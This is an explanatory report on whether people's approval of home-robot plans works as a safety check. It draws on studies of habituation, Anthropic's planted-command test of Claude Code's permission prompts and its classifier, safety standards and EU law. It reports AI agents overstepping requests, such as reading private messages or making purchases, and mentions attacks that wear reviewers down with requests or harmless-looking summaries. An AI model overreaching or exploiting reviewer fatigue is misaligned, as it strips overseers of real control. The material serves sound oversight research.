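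During a veto window, the robot should stay still. If the arm starts moving at the start of a five-second window to save time, it can travel 2.5 metres at 0.5 m/s before the window closes, and a veto can then only interrupt a movement that has already started. The window also has to be long enough for the user to notice the message, understand it and respond. The full question about the jug takes 20 seconds to read aloud, so the window for that trip should last at least 21.2 seconds, even if the user is already listening. Because somebody may object just after the window closes, the robot can start with a harmless part of the task, such as moving its empty hand slowly towards the jug. If a veto then comes a second late, the water is still on the table.

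## Whether people refuse bad plans or approve by habit

A robot that asks at the right moment, shows an accurate preview and does only what the user approved will still carry a jug over a laptop if the user taps yes without looking. Researchers have measured how often people approve without looking, but mostly among pilots, hospital staff and people using software agents. No published study seems to have followed people for weeks or months as they approve or refuse a home robot's plans. Short experiments with robots usually measure something related, such as trust, workload or how quickly people react to a mistake.

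### Guessing whether a robot will succeed

To refuse a bad plan, people need some idea of when a robot will fail. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested this online with 112 people, 11 of whom they later excluded. Each participant judged 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator, from published tests of real robots. For each task, they saw the request, a still picture and up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimated chance of success, its most likely way of failing, and the same two details for a similar task. They rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success matching the robot's real success rate.

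Only the estimated chance of success made people's predictions significantly more accurate, and with it they were still right only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so predicting success every time would have been more accurate, though it would have caught no failures. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants because the researchers inferred predictions from a five-point scale and counted a neutral answer as a predicted failure. But even when people were most confident of success, the estimated chance averaged only about 76%. A real robot's estimates would probably be less accurate than those in the study, which the researchers took from the robots' actual results.

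Descriptions of likely failures didn't make predictions significantly more accurate, though most participants found the descriptions useful. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a robot arm try to put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. One asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried about a can falling on their ceramic tile floor.

People were bad at estimating p, the chance of a bad plan in the earlier formula, but they know a lot about L, the loss it would cause. For example, a user can't tell how often a robot drops jugs but knows that the laptop holds the only copy of a thesis. That is a reason to mention the possible damage in the confirmation question. However, nobody in either study had to approve or refuse anything, so the results don't show what people would do with this knowledge.

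### What people approved in Claude Code

The largest direct test of approval concerns software. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

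Anthropic also ran an experiment to find out whether people notice danger. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

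The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier (a separate AI model that judges each command), blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
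| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, people caught 6, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This suggests that a home robot's user adds little as a second check on dangers that software can already recognise. The user may add more where software lacks facts, such as who owns a laptop, but the experiment didn't include such cases.

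People's refusal rate also fell, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

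Anthropic has a stake in these results. It published them to announce that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default on several paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It also says teams using the automatic mode produce about 25% more code changes. The study has had no independent peer review, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

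The test may also have made the classifier look more reliable than it is, because the commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the company's agent had gone further than the user wanted. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. The post warns that the classifier is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

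The testers' result may be too low for ordinary use, because they had nothing of their own to lose and were probably less careful than ordinary users. It could also be too high, since they knew that someone was evaluating them and probably took more care as a result. Figures from real work don't settle the matter. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But another AI model graded the harm, and people who prefer manual approval may use the agent for different jobs.

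### Why 97% approval doesn't prove inattention

A user who approves 97% of requests may be careless, or nearly all the requests may be fine. If b is again the share of bad requests, d the catch rate and f the needless refusal rate, the approval rate is

A = (1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × (1 − d)

Suppose one request in a hundred is bad. An attentive user who refuses every bad request and 2% of the good ones approves 97.0% of all requests. An inattentive user who misses every bad request and refuses 3% of the good ones, perhaps by tapping the wrong button, also approves 97.0%. Anyone who looks only at the approval rate can't tell these users apart.

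The 39% rejection rate for plans is just as ambiguous. People may read plans more carefully than commands, plans may be wrong more often, or users may reject a reasonable plan to ask for a small change.

Measuring attention directly requires knowing which requests are bad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the user misses. Anthropic's swapped command was a test of this kind, so the 13.6% is far more informative than the 97%.

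Long-term records of approvals have the same weakness as the 97% figure. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, while comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest reviews to the latest. In the same projects, approvals of code written by humans fell over the first half of the year, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

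Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and all the main agents received updates during the period. People who approved more and commented less may well have been approving by habit, but the change was reasonable if the agents were making fewer mistakes. A home robot's owner could likewise have good reason to check less after a year of software updates, if the robot made fewer mistakes.

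### How often people catch a planted fault

People in other experiments have caught a much higher share of bad actions than those in Anthropic's. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

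Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the refusal rate rises to about 68%. People most often refused a public post saying that they were travelling (79%).

The table compares these results with those from two studies in earlier sections, one of volunteers who judged an agent's requests and one of people served by a robot in a mock restaurant.

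| Study | Who decided | How common the faults were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the interface |
| Terashima and colleagues | People served by a robot | 15 of 50 tasks | About 53%, by pressing a button afterwards |

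The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the frequency of faults is a plausible one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. In the earlier example, the jug's plan was bad 3% of the time, which is much closer to 1% than to 50%. The higher catch rates in the table are therefore probably better than a household would achieve.

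Paying attention also isn't always enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code with hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked a detailed list of the steps an agent had taken on a computer and missed small errors with large effects. Someone could likewise check that each object in a robot's ten-step plan goes to the right place without checking what lies between the table and the sink.

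### When people stop reading or switch the prompts off

People who are used to approving every request may turn the requests off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking ("YOLO mode"). In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. At least six reports involved both.

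In most of these 105 cases, therefore, people had turned off the prompts, usually to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session, rather than clicking yes without reading. A catch rate measured only among people who still receive prompts leaves this group out. The group is large among Claude Code users. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A robot maker that offers an "always allow" button would have to include the households that press it, counting each one's catch rate as zero for the actions the button covers.

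The 290 reports can't show how often approval works, because people don't post complaints when a prompt saves their files, and Zhong and colleagues don't know how many sessions went well. User review was also a less common factor than weaknesses in the surrounding software, which contributed to 218 reports. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners about their habits in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests:

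| What they say they do | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

One practitioner said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another complained that working with an agent makes little sense if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are. Nearly half say they read carefully, but only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. However, these were different groups doing different work.

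The answers about risky requests are more encouraging because they suggest that people don't treat every prompt alike. But people can be more careful with risky prompts only if they can tell which ones are risky. In Anthropic's test, most people approved clearly dangerous commands, perhaps because they had stopped reading before they reached the dangerous part.

Attackers could exploit habitual approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

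### Pilots, browser warnings and hospital orders

Evidence that people approve things without noticing what is wrong with them is older than AI agents. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots in *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001). The pilots flew eight simulated descents, following instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction included incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry out a sensible instruction in the wrong way. The automation needed the pilot's consent, so a pilot who noticed the conflict could have refused.

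Pilots often missed conflicts with the automation, especially under time pressure. They were worst at noticing when it was about to carry out a sensible instruction wrongly, and they missed this most often when it did more than they expected. Someone who reads "I'll take the jug to the sink" could easily make the same mistake, because the goal is fine and the fault is in the route. Olson and Sarter attributed the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation, combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

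Habituation is easiest to see in research on security warnings. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Brock Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning and fell further with more repetitions. The drop was smaller for warnings whose appearance kept changing. Less activity doesn't prove that people overlooked a danger, because the brain also responds less to any familiar picture it can recognise quickly.

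*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Anthony Vance and colleagues, measured both people's attention to repeated warnings and whether they heeded them. Brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week showed that attention fell with repetition but recovered partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people received privacy warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance changed. Among older studies, this experiment is probably the closest to an approval step at home, because people used their own devices and the warnings arrived over weeks.

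Repetition doesn't make every warning useless, though. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to real users of Firefox and Chrome. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear when nothing is wrong, they continued past a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Firefox's lower rate for certificate warnings may be partly because it remembered exceptions, so its users saw fewer repeats. People may learn which warnings are worth heeding, and an owner whose robot asks about every plate learns that its questions are usually pointless.

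The best evidence that some kinds of confirmation prevent more errors than others comes from hospitals. Jason Adelman and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published as *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (2013), with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. Clinicians either had no confirmation step, saw the patient's identity and confirmed it with one click, or had to retype the patient's initials, sex and age.

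The single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% interval 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Because such errors are rare, these figures are close to the share of errors that each check prevented, so the single click left about five in six errors in place.

The researchers counted orders that a clinician placed, soon withdrew and then entered for another patient. Of the cases they checked beforehand, 76% were real mix-ups. The count leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The researchers also didn't measure attention, so retyping may have helped because people looked at the name, or because it slowed them down long enough to remember which patient they meant. Retyping suits this error particularly well, since clinicians have to enter the same detail they get wrong, the patient's identity. For the jug, the equivalent would be to ask the user to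 name what it will pass over.

### What changes in a kitchen

Approval seems likely to work better in a kitchen than in a coding session for several reasons, most obviously because there are fewer prompts. A programmer may answer dozens or hundreds in a day, while a robot that asks only about the glass and the jug asks two questions per dinner. At that rate, a user would take 25 evenings to reach the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst, and attention partly recovers between days.

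But fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers. Yan also tested a version in which an AI model handled the routine actions, so people received 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among those who decided on everything. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. A single session of 18 prompts may be too short for people to tire. They may also have trusted the model to have removed the dangerous actions, as a robot's owner might.

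People should find it easier to judge a plan when they can see the objects involved. Few people can tell from a line of code what a program will do to their files, but most people know that water can ruin a laptop. An approval question that shows the water and the laptop lets users judge a risk they understand. It wouldn't help with a slipping grip or a hidden glass, and the pilots show that people who understand a goal can still overlook how a machine will try to reach it.

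A home robot also moves slowly and can wait for an answer, which removes one source of the time pressure that made the pilots' results worse. But users have their own time pressure. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he wouldn't read anything with three hours left to deliver something, and a parent with dinner on the stove and a crying child has less time than that.

Householders may not check plans much more carefully than Anthropic's testers did, even though a householder could lose a laptop and the testers risked nothing. The people in the 290 reports were mostly using agents on their own computers, and many had still switched the prompts off. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. People may relax at home because nobody else will hold them to account.

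Distraction is clearly a problem at home, because the robot's question interrupts whatever the user is doing instead of the chore. The user also wants to approve the plan, since refusing it leaves the dishes on the table. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that an agent's work be checked by someone who doesn't benefit from approving it, but in a household the person checking nearly always does benefit.

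Lack of training may matter less than one would expect. Professional testers had the lowest catch rate in the table, and the people from outside the software industry did much better on a task about everyday life. Training would still help householders predict how robots fail, which is the part they get wrong. An owner who has watched the robot drop a few plastic cups would probably judge the wine glass better than one who has only seen the advertisement.

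Years of repetition are the most serious difference, because no experiment has covered them. Suppose the robot asks about the glass and the jug every evening for a year, and, as assumed earlier, 2% of the glass plans and 3% of the jug plans are bad. About 18 of the 730 questions would then concern a bad plan. A user who always taps yes would be right 97.5% of the time and save most of the four hours that reading the questions would take. A user who caught bad plans at the 17% rate from the early part of Anthropic's sessions would refuse about three of the 18, falling to about one at the 5% rate from the later part.

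The question about the glass breaks even at a catch rate of about 10%, so it would be worth asking only in the first case, while the question about the jug would be worth asking in both. Until tests in real homes show otherwise, a sensible maker would assume a catch rate near the lower figure for any question that a household sees every day. This is a judgement from indirect evidence. People at home might catch more bad plans than that, especially if the robot asks rarely and the danger is easy to see, but the maker should have to demonstrate it.

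### What an approval step still achieves

Approval is most worth keeping for whole plans. Claude Code users reject plans 13 times as often as single commands. This may be partly because users see a plan before the work starts, when they still have the goal in mind, and the plan describes what will happen in terms of that goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes per-action approval as already "showing strain", and mentions reviewing plans before execution and flagging irreversible actions among the ways to go beyond it.

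In a small robot study by Merlo and colleagues, people correcting a wiping plan noticed when the language model made a change that didn't make sense. People who are correcting a plan have a reason to read it, but the owner of a robot that is usually reliable may not expect to find anything wrong.

Nobody in these studies planted a fault in a plan and counted how many people missed it, so we don't know how often people catch faulty plans. But people are the best available check on their own preferences, even if they are a poor check on dangerous commands. A task plan lets the user object to emptying the jug, for example, while a classifier has no way to look up whether anyone wants the water.

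An approval step also keeps the robot still if nobody answers, however little attention people pay to the plans they approve. Even a habitual yes means that somebody was awake and had the phone at hand.

Earlier studies of household robots and the correction button suggest that feeling in control is a benefit in itself. An owner who feels powerless may never let the robot near the table. But this feeling is a poor guide to safety. Yan also let some people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. They stopped about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the people who decided on everything, but reported just as much control.

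### When approval mostly shifts the blame

A more cynical view is that approval steps protect the robot's maker. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person with little real control over an automated system can end up absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

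The numbers for the jug fit this view. In a thousand trips with 30 bad plans and a catch rate of 5%, the user refuses one or two of the bad plans. The other 28 or so go ahead, and the robot's log records each one as approved by a person. Similarly, in Yan's experiment, the assistant carried out 148 unrequested actions for people who had set rules in advance, and 133 of those actions followed an explicit yes. Anyone who read only the log would conclude that the users had wanted nearly all of these actions.

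A maker that can point to a log of the user's approvals has less reason to improve the planner. Making the planner keep liquids away from electronics takes far more work than adding a button labelled "Carry it anyway". Whether tapping that button should count against the user is a legal question, but the seven-hundredth tap in a year is very weak evidence of informed agreement.

The record can also count against the maker if it includes what the user saw. If the log contains the preview and the preview left out the laptop, the user approved a different plan from the one the robot carried out. If the log contains every answer from a household and how quickly each one came, it may show that people there had stopped reading the questions months earlier. A maker that collects those figures would know that its approval step had stopped working, and would find it hard to claim afterwards that it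 had relied on the user's judgement.

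## Judging whether an approval step is good enough: tests, safety standards and law

In experiments so far, people have caught between one in seven and three in four bad plans, and none of these people had lived with a home robot for months. A maker therefore has to measure how well its own approval step works, in homes and with plans it knows to be bad, rather than rely on a catch rate from one of those studies.

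### Planting bad plans among good ones

Airports already test attention this way. Their X-ray software occasionally inserts a picture of a fictitious weapon into the image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. A robot maker could do the same with previews:

1. The test team writes realistic bad plans, preferably based on the robot's own recorded failures, such as taking the wrong jug or crossing the laptop. Each household adds results it would object to, since only the owner knows that the leftover wine is for tomorrow. Two people who didn't design the preview then try to find the fault in each plan. If they can't, the plan tests the preview (s in the formula d = s × r) and not the user's attention (r).
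2. Software mixes the bad plans in at random moments, at about the rate at which the robot really produces them. A higher rate would give quicker results, but it would also keep people unusually alert.
3. Each planted plan exists only as a preview, with no motor commands behind it. The robot therefore can't touch the jug, even if the user approves and every other safeguard fails.
4. The test runs through weeks of ordinary use, long enough for habituation to set in.
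5. The software records each answer, how long it took, how many questions came before it that evening and how many since the test began. Households that switch the questions off stay in the results with a catch rate of zero.
6. Before the first question, the maker writes down the catch rate it needs.

The robot also has to respond when a user approves a planted plan. If it announces a test, the user will probably be more careful for a while. If it says it has noticed a problem, the user may conclude that it catches its own mistakes. A neutral response such as "I'm leaving the jug for now", with a full explanation at the end of the study, probably distorts the results least.

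### What a thousand plans can show

Suppose that 1 plan in 200 is bad, and that users refuse 60% of bad plans and 5% of good ones. Among 1,000 plans, they would refuse 3 of the 5 bad ones and about 50 of the 995 good ones, so only about one refusal in 18 would be justified.

This can still be worthwhile. At €0.08 per question, the thousand questions cost €80, and at €1 per needless refusal, the 50 refusals cost €50. To break even, the three refusals of bad plans have to save €130, or about €43 each. Saving a €40 wine glass each time would fall just short of that, while saving a €1,000 laptop each time would far exceed it.

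A test of 1,000 plans, five of which should be refused, measures the needless refusal rate quite well but the catch rate very poorly. Fifty refusals among the 995 acceptable plans give a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 6.6% for the needless refusal rate, while three catches out of five give an interval of 23% to 88% for the catch rate.

A larger test might plant 60 bad plans, of which people catch 30. A standard formula for the uncertainty of a measured share, the Wilson interval, is

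(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the measured share (0.5), n is the number of bad plans (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The middle of the interval is 0.5, and the part after the ± is about 0.12 after the division. The true catch rate therefore probably lies between 38% and 62%. To narrow the interval to five percentage points either way, the maker would need to test about 385 bad plans.

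Including even 60 bad plans takes a lot of work at a realistic rate. If 1 plan in 200 is bad, the test needs 12,000 questions. A household that answers two questions every evening for eight weeks answers 112, so the maker has to recruit about 107 households. Answers from the same household also tend to be similar. If 20 households each received three of the 60 bad plans, and the correlation between answers from the same household was 0.3, those 60 answers would carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. The interval would then widen to roughly 35% to 65%.

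An overall catch rate can hide a decline. In the invented results below, people catch half of the bad plans overall.

| Questions answered before the bad plan | Bad plans caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 36 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 37 to 73 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 74 to 111 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |

The owner of a two-year-old robot would be more like the people in the last row, or worse, so a maker should judge its approval step by the late results. It should make the same table for needless refusals, and another for position within an evening, since the tenth question after dinner may get less attention than the first. If refusals of bad plans and needless refusals both fall, people are probably approving more of everything without looking. If only needless refusals fall, they have learned to tell good plans from bad ones.

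### Choosing a pass mark

The formula for asking gives the lowest catch rate at which a question pays for itself:

d = (c + (1 − p) × f × V) / (p × L)

With the same assumptions (p = 0.005, c = €0.08, f = 0.05 and V = €1), the top line is about €0.13. For the wine glass, p × L is €0.20, so the catch rate must be at least 65%. For the jug, p × L is €5, so a catch rate of 3% is enough. A maker that measured 30 catches out of 60 should use the bottom of the interval, 38%, to be cautious. At that rate, the question about the jug passes easily, but the question about the glass fails.

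But a confirmation question can be worth asking and still leave the trip unsafe. A robot that carries the jug past the laptop every evening makes 365 trips a year, of which about 1.8 are bad. If users catch half of those, the household still loses nearly one laptop a year. No household would accept that loss, so the planner has to improve or the robot has to leave the jug alone. A maker therefore needs a second pass mark, for the damage that remains after people have answered.

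### Why the test needs a comparison group

An approval step with a 50% catch rate doesn't necessarily halve the damage, because the step can change what people do around the robot. An owner who expects a question may stop clearing laptops off the table. Someone who refuses a plan may carry the jug and spill the water themselves. People may also tire of the questions and use the robot less, in which case accidents would fall only because the robot does less work.

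To claim that an approval step reduced damage, the maker has to assign households at random to robots with and without the step, keep everything else the same, and count damage per finished chore, including chores people finish by hand. Comparing the same homes before and after the step was added wouldn't be enough, since a software update during the same weeks could also reduce accidents.

Suppose that damage occurs on 5 trips in 1,000 without the approval step and on 2 in 1,000 with it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about

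7.84 × (0.005 + 0.002) / (0.005 − 0.002)² ≈ 6,100 trips

That is about 55 households per group for eight weeks, or more if accidents cluster in certain homes. A third group, whose robots never carry open liquids past electronics, could be just as informative. If those households had the least damage and few complaints, the maker could remove the question.

### What a maker may not test in somebody's home

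The comparison group creates an ethical problem because its robots act without asking. The trial therefore has to use only objects that can't hurt anyone and that the maker will replace, such as cheap glasses. For the jug, the maker can fit a lid and count the movements that would have spilled water without it. Plans with knives, hot liquids or medication should be confined to a mock kitchen, even as previews.

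Planted previews mislead people, so each adult in the home should agree in advance that some previews will be false and that the robot will never carry those out. This warning probably makes them more alert, which makes the catch rate somewhat too high. The maker should say so in its results rather than keep the test secret. Guests and small children haven't agreed to the test, so the software should suspend it when there are visitors and never ask a child to approve a planted preview. A person with dementia might be frightened by a robot that proposes to throw away their letters, and might not remember the explanation.

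The worst side effect of planting bad plans would be that users approve an alarming preview just to get rid of it, assuming it is probably a test. If the robot produced as many real bad plans as planted ones, that assumption would be wrong half the time. Households should therefore know from the start that it is right to refuse a bad preview, whether it is real or planted. The maker should also end the test in any home where people begin to treat it as a game.

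### Where a user's yes ranks among safety measures

ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machinery safety, ranks protective measures for designers. According to *3-step Method*, a guide from the sensor maker Keyence, inherently safe design comes first, followed by safeguards and complementary measures, then information for use. Measures that users take to protect themselves form a separate group.

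In a predecessor of the current standard, ISO (2003) explained the order of the three steps by saying that safe design is likely to stay effective, whereas experience has shown that even good safeguards may fail and people may not follow information. This is much the same as the argument about habitual approval. ISO's draft revision of the current standard keeps the three-step method.

| Priority | For the jug and the laptop | Needs the user's attention? |
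|---|---|---|
| Safe design | A planner that routes liquids away from electronics, or a jug with a lid | No |
| Safeguards | A limit on tilt, and an automatic stop if the jug slips | No |
| Information | "A spill could ruin the laptop" | Yes |
| The user's own measures | Refusing the plan, or moving the laptop | Yes |

An approval step belongs in several rows. The software that keeps the robot still until somebody answers works like a safeguard, but one tap switches it off. The preview and the question are information. The decision is the user's, and it resembles the permit-to-work systems that ISO 12100:2010 lists among users' measures. In those systems, a supervisor has to sign before a dangerous job begins, but supervisors do this as part of their job and have usually been trained.

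The user's approval ranks last among safety measures, and a maker can't use it to make up for a missing lid or tilt limit. A simple check for injury risk is to assume the user approves everything and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The ranking is still good advice for preventing damage to a laptop, but according to ISO's summary, ISO 12100 doesn't deal with damage to property or domestic animals.

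### What ISO 13482 requires of home robots

The standard that applies most closely to household robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It deals mainly with hazards to people but includes hazards to property and domestic animals "where appropriate", so it can cover the laptop.

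According to *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from BSI, Britain's national standards body, a maker has to assess the risks of each model, including navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot. The robot must stay stable while carrying a load, stay within a space where it can't do harm, respect a speed limit that depends on the task, and stop safely when it senses an obstacle. The maker also has to reduce the chance of a wrong decision and limit the harm if the robot makes one.

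BSI gives the example of a robot that carries a person, which should make sure the passenger is properly seated before it sets off. The robot checks this itself, and BSI doesn't mention asking anyone for approval. A maker could add an approval step as one measure among others, but the standard doesn't set a minimum share of bad plans that the step must catch.

ISO has been revising ISO 13482 for years. In June 2026 it listed the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase, and in August the 2014 edition was still the published one. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which suggests publication may be close.

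ISO's public draft of the revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), drops robots that carry people and adds cybersecurity. Its section on autonomous decisions follows the ISO 12100 order of safe design, then safeguards, then information, and ends with verification. Other sections cover people's awareness of robots, status displays and protection against unauthorised use, all of which are relevant to an approval step. The draft excludes cleaning robots that have their own standards, but it includes a robot with several uses if one of them falls within its scope, so a humanoid that vacuums and fetches drinks would be covered. The scope statement is limited primarily to human safety and no longer mentions property. If the final text keeps that wording, the laptop will have less protection than it has now.

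A two-legged robot can fall over when it loses power, so a stop that is safe for a wheeled robot could make a humanoid fall and drop the jug it is carrying. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), more than 120 experts from 17 countries are writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance, with publication planned for about May 2028. The standard is for industrial robots, so it won't automatically cover household robots.

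All these standards are voluntary, but BSI points out that a court could use ISO 13482 as a benchmark of good practice after a serious incident, even against a company that never claimed to follow it.

### What EU law requires, and from when

| Law | Applies from | Relevance to an approval step | Does it cover home robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Safe design comes first, and some machines have to explain their planned actions | Uncertain if the robot counts as a household appliance |
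| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in products | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Only if its AI is "high-risk" |
| Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | The maker pays for damage caused by a defect | Yes |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Makers must apply it from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Annex III makes the ranking of protective measures a legal requirement. Makers must remove hazards by design where they can, then add protection, and only then inform users about the remaining risks. They must also consider misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour, and it is predictable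 that users will approve a robot's plans out of habit.

The same annex comes close to requiring a preview. It covers machines that can work with varying degrees of autonomy and have "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through machine learning. Where relevant, makers must design such a machine to communicate clearly to operators what it is going to do and why. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These rules don't require it to wait for approval. It is also debatable whether a network that stopped learning at the factory counts as self-evolving.

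It is also unclear whether the regulation covers a robot like NEO. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a compliance guide, lists household appliances for domestic use among the exclusions. The exclusion in Article 2 applies to appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a home robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. But a general-purpose humanoid may not count as a household appliance. The new ISO 13482 includes an annex that relates it to the Machinery Regulation, so its drafters evidently expect the regulation to cover at least some service robots. A robot intended for professional use, such as by a cleaning company, would be harder to exclude. Any consumer robot that the regulation doesn't cover must still meet the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024 and sets a general requirement that consumer products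 be safe.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. An approval step could help meet all these requirements, but the article doesn't require approval of single actions. Its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so property damage, such as a wet laptop, is at most a secondary concern.

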